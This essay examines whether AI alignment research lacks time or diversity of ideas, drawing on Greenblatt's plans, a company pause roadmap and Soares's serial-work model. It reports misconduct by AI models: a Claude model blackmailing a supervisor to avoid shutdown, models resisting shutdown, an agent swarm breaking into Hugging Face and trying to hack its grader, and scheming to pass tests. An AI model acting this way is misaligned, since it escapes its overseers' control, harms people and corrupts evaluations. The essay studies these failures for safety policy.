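# Whether AI alignment research is limited by time or by variety of ideas

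## The question and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even where they cannot check what it does. Companies that build large AI models, universities, government institutes and non-profit groups all work on it. Researchers disagree about what the field lacks most. Some think it is short of time, either for work on the strongest models or for slow theoretical thinking. Others think it is short of ideas, and that too many people are trying variants of the same few methods.

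The disagreement matters for policy on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Several companies now compete to develop them. Consolidation would bring that development into one project, while pluralism would keep several separately run projects. If alignment research lacks time, consolidation looks attractive because a project without close rivals has less reason to hurry. Pluralism looks better if the research lacks ideas, since separate projects may try different things.

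### What alignment researchers do

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can judge its results. Empirical alignment research is like ordinary science. Researchers run experiments on models, and later experiments can show that they misread earlier ones. Conceptual alignment research seeks the right ideas and theory. No experiment or formal proof can settle whether a piece of conceptual work is right, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing.

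A fault in Anthropic's Claude models is an example of the empirical kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a 2025 test in which a Claude 4 model had access to fictional emails. The emails implied that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

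In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. Anthropic considered whether training in good conduct had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether it had spilled over from training in other skills. They concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that without relevant training, the model fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, probably including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

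The team needed several attempts to correct the fault. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation, but the average rate of misconduct over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its conduct in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. But all these examples closely resembled the tests, and a model can pass a familiar test without behaving better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The team then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This set was about 1/28 the size of their largest set of test-like examples, but training on it gave equally good results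 on the tests and better results on a broader audit.

Researchers use the term "iteration" for this cycle of training a model, finding its faults, changing the method and training again. The cycle continues after a successful repair. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotage of code and help with fraud.

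The shutdown problem, an example of the conceptual kind, is to work out what an agent must be like to let people switch it off and still be good at its job. Nate Soares and colleagues posed a version of it in 2015. In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about it, which Thorstad sets out. In Thornley's setup, an agent has a shutdown button that somebody might press, and it can leave the probability of a press alone, lower it or raise it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). He also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Given these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to bring it about.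 An agent that leaves the decision to people must therefore have no preference between what it expects with the button pressed and what it expects with it unpressed.

Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it describes the dangerous case. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than drop it, but drops it when he asks. An agent that cares about what people want could likewise prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Such an agent would mind tampering after a request, because that would mean defying the people who made it. The request would also be evidence that carrying on might end in catastrophe. Advocates of the theorem can reply that future AI systems may care little about human wishes, but Thorstad answers that they must then defend that claim, because the theorem does not establish it.

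Experiments bear on this dispute but don't settle it. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Adding an instruction to comply lowered the rate to 2% or less in two of them and to 72% in the third, Grok 4. However, none of the models was about to cause serious harm, so the results provide little evidence about a system that is.

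A question can move from one kind of work to the other. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's theory, have since trained small agents in simple grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and so no motive to resist being cut short. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up gains that a longer run would bring, and people can now measure that loss as well as debate it. Researchers differ sharply about how much each kind of work matters. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that counts, and others who think it is basically irrelevant.

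### Time, labour and variety

"More alignment research" can mean more years, more people working or more ideas being tried, and any of these can increase without the others. For example, a small dairy might want to win a prize with a new hard cheese, but each wheel must age for six months before anyone can taste it.

Suppose the fair is seven months away and fifty neighbours offer to help. They can fill the cellar in a day, so the dairy has plenty of labour, but it has too little time to taste the first batch, adjust the recipe and age a second. Suppose instead that the fair is five years away and the dairy has a full staff, but every batch starts from the same bacterial culture, which makes the cheese bitter. Years of adjusting the salt and temperature will not help, because the dairy lacks variety in its cultures. Or the dairy may have five years and a dozen promising cultures but be short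 of labour, with only one worker, who can manage two batches a year.

Serial time is the calendar time needed for a chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before it, however many people work on them. In the dairy, ageing takes serial time. Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares such a chain to building a skyscraper, where the structure of one storey must be in place before work on the next can begin. Parallelizable work is work that people can split and do at the same time, like filling the moulds, so more people can finish it sooner. Total labour, which researchers often count in person-years, can mislead because it doesn't distinguish between the two. A hundred people working for one year and ten people working for ten years supply the same number of person-years, but only the smaller group can get through a chain of ten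 one-year steps.

Repairing the Claude models involved both parallel and sequential work. Given enough computing power, researchers can try many versions of a training set largely in parallel. But Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude because the advice conversations had worked so well, and that step had to wait for the earlier result. They also favoured a form of training that let them run each trial quickly, which shortened the wait between steps but did not remove it.

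The history of the shutdown problem is harder to interpret. Eleven years separate the 2015 paper from the 2026 work on agents without a preference for longer runs. We can't tell from the dates alone whether each idea needed the previous one and time to mature, or whether more people working on the problem in 2016 would have reached the same point by 2018.

Variety of ideas here means the number of independent approaches, which can be much smaller than the number of projects. Approaches are independent if their failures have different causes, so that one can succeed where another fails. Correlated approaches share an assumption and so tend to fail together. If ten approaches each have a one-in-ten chance of working and are fully independent, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If all ten succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the chance is still 10%,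 even if different teams run them.

Much of today's empirical work assumes that researchers who generate training examples can read what models produce and judge whether it is acceptable. Jan Leike of Anthropic warns in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that many current methods will not work the same way once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks. A dozen training sets that depend on this judgment would then become unreliable together. Thornley's line of work rests on a different assumption, about the structure of an agent's preferences, so it could survive that change. It is not wholly independent, though, because researchers still have to train the preferences into a model and establish that they hold in untested situations, where the first repairs of Claude fell short.

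Trying a variety of ideas can partly make up for a lack of time. A dairy with time for only one round of aging before a fair does better with ten different cheese recipes than with ten copies of one, but it can't use the taste of the first round to invent an eleventh recipe. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how much alignment research can be done in parallel, like the ten recipes, and how much depends on earlier results, like the eleventh.

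### When the time comes

What alignment researchers can do in a year depends on whether the relevant models exist yet. Anthropic's researchers could not have traced the blackmail to its cause before there was a model that blackmailed. The theory of the shutdown problem needed no such model, so researchers could work on it earlier.

Ord described a trade-off between starting AI safety research early and waiting. People see distant dangers poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one part of AI safety may learn at the end that another part mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Serial depth, his term for the number of steps that must be done in sequence, favours an early start, but it was the factor he felt least sure about. The examples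 he knew from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how many years ahead research on a deep problem has to begin.

Others expect most of the work to happen near the end. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports, with some scepticism, the view that researchers will do most of the relevant safety work at "crunch time", when AI systems can do much of it for them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, reports forecasts that most alignment work will fall within a critical period of six to twelve months. The paper disputes their assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with the abilities of AI systems, and hence with the danger. If the forecasts are right, a few extra months in that period could be worth more than several years before it, but if they are wrong, a field that had waited would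 still have its chain of steps to complete.

How much a delay is worth also depends on what researchers can do with it. Nick Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models when to launch an AI system far beyond human ability, counting only the interests of people now alive. In the basic version, with a starting risk of catastrophe of 20%, the best delay is about 2.6 years if safety work halves the risk each year, about eight months if it cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and zero if it cuts the risk by a hundredth each year. For many settings of his fuller model, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so that the extra time comes when the models already exist. A model that gave weight to future generations would count extinction as a much greater loss and could favour longer waits, but the best delay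 would still depend on the pace of safety work.

Proposals to "buy time" therefore add time at different points. A general slowdown in AI development adds time before the next models arrive. Lead time is the months or years by which a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, which it could use for safety work once its own model exists. Conceptual researchers can use either kind of time, but researchers who study the faults of the strongest models need time after those models exist, as well as access to them.

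### From a shortage to a project structure

Arguments about how many projects there should be often claim that alignment research lacks some resource, that a certain project structure supplies it, and that this structure is therefore better for alignment. People who think the missing resource is time argue this way for a single project, and people who think it is independent ideas argue this way for several. Both arguments can fail at the same steps.

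The claim about what alignment research lacks can be false or too vague to use. The field may need more time with frontier models but not much more time before those models exist, or it may mainly lack labour. It may also lack both time and ideas, in which case the argument supports both structures and doesn't help choose between them.

Even if alignment research is correctly judged to lack time or variety of ideas, the proposed structure may not supply what is missing. A single project may still race against a foreign rival, and its managers may use any lead to advance capabilities. Several projects may hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, which would give the field more laboratories but few additional ideas.

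The conclusion can also be false when both premises are true. A structure may provide one thing alignment needs but remove another. For example, a single project might gain a year but lose the team whose method would have worked. The gain may also be too small to matter, or there may be an easier way to get it without changing the number of projects, such as grants for unusual lines of research or rules that slow every developer equally.

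A sound argument of this form would settle only which structure is better for alignment. The number of projects also affects how much power any one of them holds, how well developers can protect their models from theft, and how rival states respond. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) takes up considerations like these and argues, very tentatively, against a single project, chiefly because it would concentrate power.

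## The case that alignment needs unhurried work on frontier models

Some faults appear only once models are quite capable, and researchers can't trace their causes before then. People who think alignment research mainly lacks time on the strongest models start from this observation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to explain why he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 and now calls for one. He thinks the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models.

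Amodei's main example is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack into the system that graded their performance, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Researchers could hardly have found this failure in a model that only answers questions, because it arose when many agents worked together.

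Such a discovery should start a new cycle of iteration. In the version Anthropic's researchers describe, they audit a model during training with many methods at once. If they see signs of misalignment, they quickly look for the approximate cause, undo as much as necessary of the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes how an already capable model behaves), and try again. Extra staff can make a cycle more thorough and perhaps shorter, but each cycle still has to wait for the previous one to finish.

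New generations of models add further cycles. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He expects the way developers build AI to change fundamentally several times before they reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Each change may involve several training runs and many adjustments. He thinks developers will probably have to halt several times and may have to restart some runs with a different design. Even short halts would add up to much more than a few months.

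Competition discourages these halts. Kokotajlo compares a safe AI system to a safe car, which costs more than an unsafe one because somebody must pay for the seat belts and airbags. Researchers call the extra resources an aligned system requires, including time, the alignment tax or safety tax. If a rival is three weeks behind, a developer that stops for two months to find the cause of a fault loses its lead, so it will be tempted to correct the symptom and carry on. A developer with a secure lead can finish the cycle, so people who accept this argument want either the leading developer to have such a lead or all developers to slow down together.

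### Time near the end and time early on

In this argument, as in Bostrom's recommendation of a brief pause before full deployment, extra time is most useful when it comes late, because researchers can then study systems very like the dangerous ones, correct the particular models that matter and get more help from AI systems.

An early slowdown can shorten the period that matters most. If developers agree to hold back while factories keep making chips, the computing power available to them continues to grow. Kokotajlo estimates that if such an agreement later broke down, developers might resume with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would otherwise have had, and would then progress much faster. He therefore wants governments to destroy data centres built after an agreement if the agreement fails. Without some such limit on hardware, a year's delay early on could shorten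 the final period by several months.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, nevertheless recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If talks with China failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind China. On this view, an early pause is useful mainly because it might lead to a longer one later, but also because it would give developers practice at slowing down.

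How much of its lead a developer loses by slowing down early also depends on how its rivals make progress. A rival that depends mostly on stolen or leaked models slows when the leader does, so the leader loses almost none of its lead. But if the rival makes its own discoveries, the leader may use up months of lead that it will need later.

### Greenblatt's five plans

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how much the available time matters in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He describes five situations, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort, and estimates the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people.

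| Plan | Political will assumed | Time for safety work | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled rise in AI abilities | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years | Between A and E |
| C | A leading company is willing to spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Between A and E |
| D | Very little; a small team inside a company has limited computing power | No dedicated period | Between A and E |
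| E | Almost none; the remaining task is to create some | No dedicated period | 75% |

If one round of finding a fault, changing the training and checking the result takes two months, Plan C allows time for one to four rounds, Plan B for six to eighteen, and Plan A for about sixty. Two months is only an assumption, but if the rounds have to follow one another, no amount of extra staff would let Plan C fit in as many rounds as Plan A.

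The percentages are Greenblatt's personal judgements of how likely a takeover is if each situation comes about. Nobody has a record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and no experiment has reproduced the conditions of any of the plans. Another well-informed researcher with the same evidence could reasonably choose other numbers.

The fall from 75% to 7% also can't be attributed to time alone, because the plans differ in other ways. In Plan A governments cooperate and invest heavily in safety, while in Plan E hardly anyone is trying. A company in Plan E that happened to be two years ahead would not get Plan B's results, because it would not intend to use the two years for alignment. The estimates support the view that time together with a serious effort lowers the risk, but they don't show how much each contributes.

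Although Greenblatt's estimates favour taking a decade, his practical advice is largely about what to do with months. He weighs how likely each plan is as well as how risky, and recommends concentrating on improving outcomes under Plans C and D, where staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, rather than having everyone work towards Plan A.

### How to spend a short lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later wrote an alignment roadmap for a company in a situation like Plan C. It supplements *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Greenblatt, published in July 2026. The roadmap assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, slightly wider than the range Greenblatt gave for Plan C in 2025. It also assumes that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent takeover, such as slowing down for several months. Larsen and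 Greenblatt describe it as a very rough draft.

They divide the period into four phases. In the preparation phase, which has already begun, AI systems are too weak to pose major existential risks directly and don't yet speed up safety work much. The phase ends roughly when AI triples the speed of AI research and development labour.

In the next phase, mitigation and elicitation, AI systems are capable enough that scheming becomes a serious worry. A scheming system hides its real aims, for example by behaving well in tests so that its developers will trust it. These systems are also very useful for safety research, so the company guards against scheming (mitigation) while trying to get as much good work out of them as it can (elicitation).

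During the pause, the company stops increasing the general abilities of its AI systems and uses most of its lead to make the existing ones trustworthy. The pause ends with the handoff, when the company gives AI systems nearly all the work of developing their successors and making strategic decisions. After that, people inside the company no longer need a strategy of their own.

Larsen and Greenblatt would start the pause when AI systems first become capable enough that a handoff could work. With some narrow improvements, such systems could automate AI research and continuing safety work if they were also aligned. Because this threshold measures only ability, the systems may reach it while they are still untrustworthy. The company then has to make them trustworthy without making them much more powerful.

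The case for stopping there depends on how much safety research a month of pause can produce. If the company stops earlier, its AI systems contribute less to that research, and its researchers study models less like the ones they will have to trust. If it goes further, the systems become more dangerous but may not produce more usable research. Larsen and Greenblatt expect that by then, how fast people can understand and check the systems' work will limit the pace of research. They accept some extra danger in reaching the threshold in exchange for more time there.

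The company should not use all its lead in the pause. After the handoff, the AI systems will need some of that lead to align still more capable successors while rivals are catching up. If alignment takes little extra time and compute by then, the company could share its methods and expect rivals to adopt them. If it still takes a lot, rivals in a hurry will refuse to use the methods, and the systems will have to stay ahead of those rivals or find a way to stop them.

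The advice depends on the circumstances. A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier and still have enough time at the threshold. If it had reliable ways to prevent scheming in more capable systems but hadn't finished preparing the handoff, Larsen and Greenblatt think it should probably go further before pausing. They also consider having the company let rivals overtake it while it devotes everything to safety and shares the results, but they doubt that many chief executives would agree.

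Much of the work in the pause consists of creating tests that researchers can trust. A scheming model would try to pass them, so researchers first need ways to prevent scheming. To study scheming, they can look for models that really scheme, or train models to act as schemers might, though lessons from the trained models may not carry over to real schemers. They can also study other behaviour with a similar structure. One experiment used a model that expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that its user was conservative. Like a schemer, it behaved differently depending on what it believed about its situation.

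Researchers would then build tests of behaviour and correct the model until it passed. They would keep some kinds of test out of its training to catch narrow improvements like the one Anthropic saw with blackmail. Larsen and Greenblatt think this trial-and-error approach will probably work once powerful AI systems exist, but warn that building the tests could be most of the difficulty.

Researchers can do some of this work now, before the threshold, by training models to imitate scheming and by building and criticising tests. That would leave the pause for the steps that need the actual systems, such as checking whether a method that worked on an imitation also works on them.

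### Plan A's decade

In the main story of AI 2040, researchers have far more time than in the roadmap. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and to check each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers must also make their AI research public. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

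In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes its timetable. The two governments set a limit on AI abilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the most able people and use enormous numbers of these AI systems for research on alignment and other problems. The plan allows about ten years for this work, although in the story people are confident enough to hand important powers to AI systems around 2040. The pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

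Plan A therefore also includes a long pause near the point where AI systems can do the work of the best human researchers. A company following the roadmap would have only months at that point, and might have to hand over power before it had much confidence in the result. Under Plan A, many people would have access to such systems for years before the handoff, so they could repeat failed experiments and notice problems that only show up slowly.

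Even so, the available time is limited. Alexander says agreements between rival states tend to break down, citing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The scenario estimates that inspectors could miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that somebody using them would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would make dangerous AI cheaper to train. He concludes that governments should aim to finish within a decade or two, because a longer delay might bring back the race they had agreed to avoid.

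Plan A is also unlikely to happen. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. That is about twice the 7% chance of AI takeover that Greenblatt, who also worked on AI 2040, gave for his 2025 Plan A. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a total catastrophe might have other causes, but they show how far estimates can differ between people who largely agree on the plan.

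Plan A also makes the case for time without relying on a single project. In its scenario, several companies in several countries catch up with the most advanced developers, and they all keep to the same limit. The agreement gives them time, so none of them needs a secure lead over the others.

### An extra year or two

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. This is close to the time available in Greenblatt's Plan B, though Amodei wants to gain it by slowing all the leading companies. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align each one and protect it against misuse, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

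As The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for four things. Developers would run their operations more carefully, which he calls "operational excellence". They would also do more alignment research, do more interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour, and spend longer testing and evaluating their models. The extra year would matter most for work that depends on the results of these tests, such as changing a training method and checking whether the next model is better.

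Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Altman promised evaluators the same access. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leadership dismissed the proposal as Cold War thinking.

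Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) also outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also limit how quickly they could use new models to build better ones, and would slow the advance of the most capable models generally. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

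Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Larsen and Greenblatt assume leads of about this size.

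Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would add. He found that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, and a later training run can benefit from what that research finds. A six-week delay may therefore give the world very little extra time, even if six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals.

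Lifland was more hopeful about waiting periods, which prevent a developer from using a new model to improve later ones for a set time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If it kept to this while progress was rapid, he estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges, and for the longer waiting period Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. On those assumptions, Amodei's proposed waiting period alone would not provide the year or two he wants.

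### How developers can use up a lead without making models safer

A developer can use its lead for more capabilities work instead of alignment research. Larsen and Greenblatt expect this to be the usual mistake. They think companies will tend to push past the point where they should pause, then let AI systems take over more and more decisions without deliberately choosing to hand them over.

Extra time can also go to safety work other than alignment. Anthropic's six weeks were also for securing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Better security can preserve a lead, since a rival with the stolen weights would catch up at once, but it doesn't improve the model's aims. Tech Trenches' sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and attributed it to the need to prevent theft.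 Nobody outside the company could see the original date or check how it used the time.

The same sceptic points to Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a several-month lead by doing so. A company that delays a release can keep developing its next model, so rivals may gain ground without researchers gaining much time for alignment. Whether researchers gain any time depends on what the company does with the model while holding it back.

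Independent evaluators could find out how a company used its time, which is one reason Amodei wants them. However, the critique *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators can see the finished model but not the research done during a pause, they will have trouble judging whether the pause helped.

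A developer that gains a lead by working faster can shorten the time available, because it shows its rivals what is possible and they may speed up in response. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, although he thinks a leader can also persuade others to adopt better safety practices. A lead gained by slowing rivals down does not have this drawback and could lengthen the time available to everyone, so two leads of the same size could have opposite effects.

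Even careful work may miss the most dangerous faults. Kokotajlo emphasises that a capable, misaligned system might understand its situation and conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. Researchers would then get no warning from ordinary tests, and could spend months correcting visible faults without fixing the dangerous one. This weakens the analogy with ordinary engineering, where a failure usually shows engineers what to fix. Extra time helps if researchers can use it to expose hidden faults, which is why Larsen and Greenblatt devote so much of the pause to tests.

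### Whether months are enough

Larsen and Greenblatt write that their plan doesn't ensure a high degree of safety, and that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome, though the probability of that could still be below one half. This is a severe judgement on a plan that assumes responsible leaders and spends nearly the whole lead on safety. The plan is their advice for a company with little time, so it isn't evidence that a few months would be enough to make AI safe.

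Kokotajlo thinks the alignment work will probably take more than a year. If humans did all the research, he doubts a decade would be enough. His estimate falls to a few years if developers build honest, cooperative AI researchers of about human ability and run a vast number of them at perhaps a hundred times human speed. But developers would have to align those AI researchers well enough to trust their work before they could benefit from the extra labour.

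Amodei is more optimistic, but he and the AI Futures Project are partly answering different questions. His year or two is meant to reduce the risk greatly. Lifland asks how long it would take to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks that would take more than a year or two, even with AI helping with the research, and that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Both claims could be true. If two years cut the risk from 40% to 15%, that would be a large improvement, but few people would call the remaining risk small.

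In his November essay, though, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small. That claim is much closer to Lifland's standard, but the essay's critic objects that Amodei mostly asserts it. Amodei's evidence is that researchers can find and study real faults in today's models, which is a good reason to expect more time to help. How much it helps depends on how many of the remaining faults researchers can find by testing models and how many they will understand only with better theory.

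## The case that alignment needs slow conceptual work

If researchers need better theory to understand some faults, much depends on how quickly the field can produce it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks hiring can do little to speed this up. In a 2022 note he criticised a common defence of research that makes AI both more capable and better aligned. The defence appeals to differential technological development, the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. On this view, a project looks worthwhile if it yields two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress.

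Soares thinks most projects that advance both alignment and capabilities do more harm than good. He argues that a larger field could usually do their alignment work later, while their capabilities progress uses up calendar time that nobody can replace.

### Soares's model

He supposes that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 pieces that each take one person five years, and people can work on all of them at once. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Different people can work on these four at the same time, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

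Soares imagines a research problem made up of four pieces that each take one person 25 years and 180 that each take one person five years. Forty people could finish it in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and the other 36 each completing five short ones. With 184 people, the short pieces would be done after five years, but the long ones would take another twenty, and even ten thousand people would need the full 25 years. Soares expects real fields to waste much of their labour, so he also imagines 1,800 people spending ten years on the short pieces, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. They would still complete the 900 person-years of useful work that the short pieces require, and the long pieces would still take 25 years.

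Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project completes all the short work but brings AGI two years closer. The project has done nine-tenths of the research but made success impossible. AGI arrives in year 24, when each long piece is 96% complete, and unfinished pieces count for nothing in the model.

Losing two years is fatal only if the deadline is close to the 25 years the field needs. With 40 years available, the loss would do no harm, and with 15 the field would fail anyway. Since nobody knows the date, the harm depends on how likely those two years are to make the difference. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 45 years from now, the field would have a 50% chance of finishing in time, and losing two years would lower that to 45%. Five percentage points is a large loss when human survival is at stake, but a project that used up two years could still be worth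 it if it raised the chance of success by more than that in some other way.

The result also depends on how the long work divides. In each row below, the total is still 1,000 person-years, 900 of them short work.

| The 100 person-years of long work | Shortest possible time | People needed to achieve it | If AGI comes in 24 years instead of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 25-year pieces, all at once | 25 years | 40 | Success becomes failure |
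| Ten 10-year pieces, all at once | 10 years | 100 | Success either way |
| Ten 10-year pieces, in two rounds of five | 20 years | 50 | Success either way |
| Four 25-year pieces, one after another | 100 years | 10 | Failure either way |

If the remaining work consists of ten-year pieces that people can do at the same time, AGI could arrive 16 years early and the field could still finish. If it consists of four 25-year pieces that must be done one after another, the field needs 74 more years than it has, and gaining or losing two years hardly matters.

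Soares calls this a toy model and gives no measurements to support the 25-year figure, which he says feels fast to him for this kind of work. He also thinks a field may have to rebuild its basic concepts several times in succession, which would put alignment nearer the last row of the table than the first.

### Why theory might resist division

Soares's rule of thumb is that people can divide up alignment work more easily the closer it is to observing how current systems behave. His clearest example is what he calls "AI psychologizing". If researchers had built a mind they could partly understand, and had good tools for looking inside it, a large number of people could each study a different part of its thinking and pool their findings. Soares doubts researchers will get that far, but if they did, he can imagine this work taking up most of the person-years the field ever puts in.

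Researchers can't divide up a theoretical problem until they know what its parts are. Soares thinks the field lacks the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation, and therefore doesn't know how to aim an AGI reliably at a task its developers choose. He doubts that anyone can produce something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher withdraws for a few years to rework the concepts.

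Soares thinks that fields often grow up around subtly bad ideas. A generation of students learns the flawed version, and some of them become skilled enough to see what is wrong while still young enough to invent a new approach. He sees this pattern in the history of analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus), metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks the field will struggle to complete them in five years, however large and prestigious it becomes.

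Much current work falls between these extremes. In interpretability, for example, many people can study different parts of a model at once, but only after someone finds a good way to interpret models of that design.

### How well the historical cases fit

Albert Einstein had the idea that led him to general relativity in 1907 and published the final equations in 1915. Those eight years are only a third of the length of Soares's pieces. Einstein also didn't work entirely alone. His friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, pointed him to the geometry he needed, which Bernhard Riemann had begun in the 1850s. Grothendieck had even more collaborators. Jean Dieudonné wrote up much of the theory with him, and students in his seminar near Paris developed it through the 1960s. Both cases support the claim that one person's sustained thinking can set the pace for a field, but they suggest pieces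 of five or ten years.

Quantum physics fits the longer figure better. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger produced quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. Heisenberg was 23, which is consistent with Soares's account of generations, though Schrödinger was 38. But throughout those 25 years, physicists had a steady supply of measurements of light and atoms that showed where the old ideas failed. Theory and experiment alternated, so this history gives little support to the idea that theorists could make the same progress without measurements.

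All these examples are also famous successes of theory. One participant in the discussion of Soares's note objected that mathematical and theoretical work is almost uniquely serial, whereas engineering speeds up in wartime, when governments assign many more people to it. Another answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody has invented the framework, large numbers of engineers can build on it.

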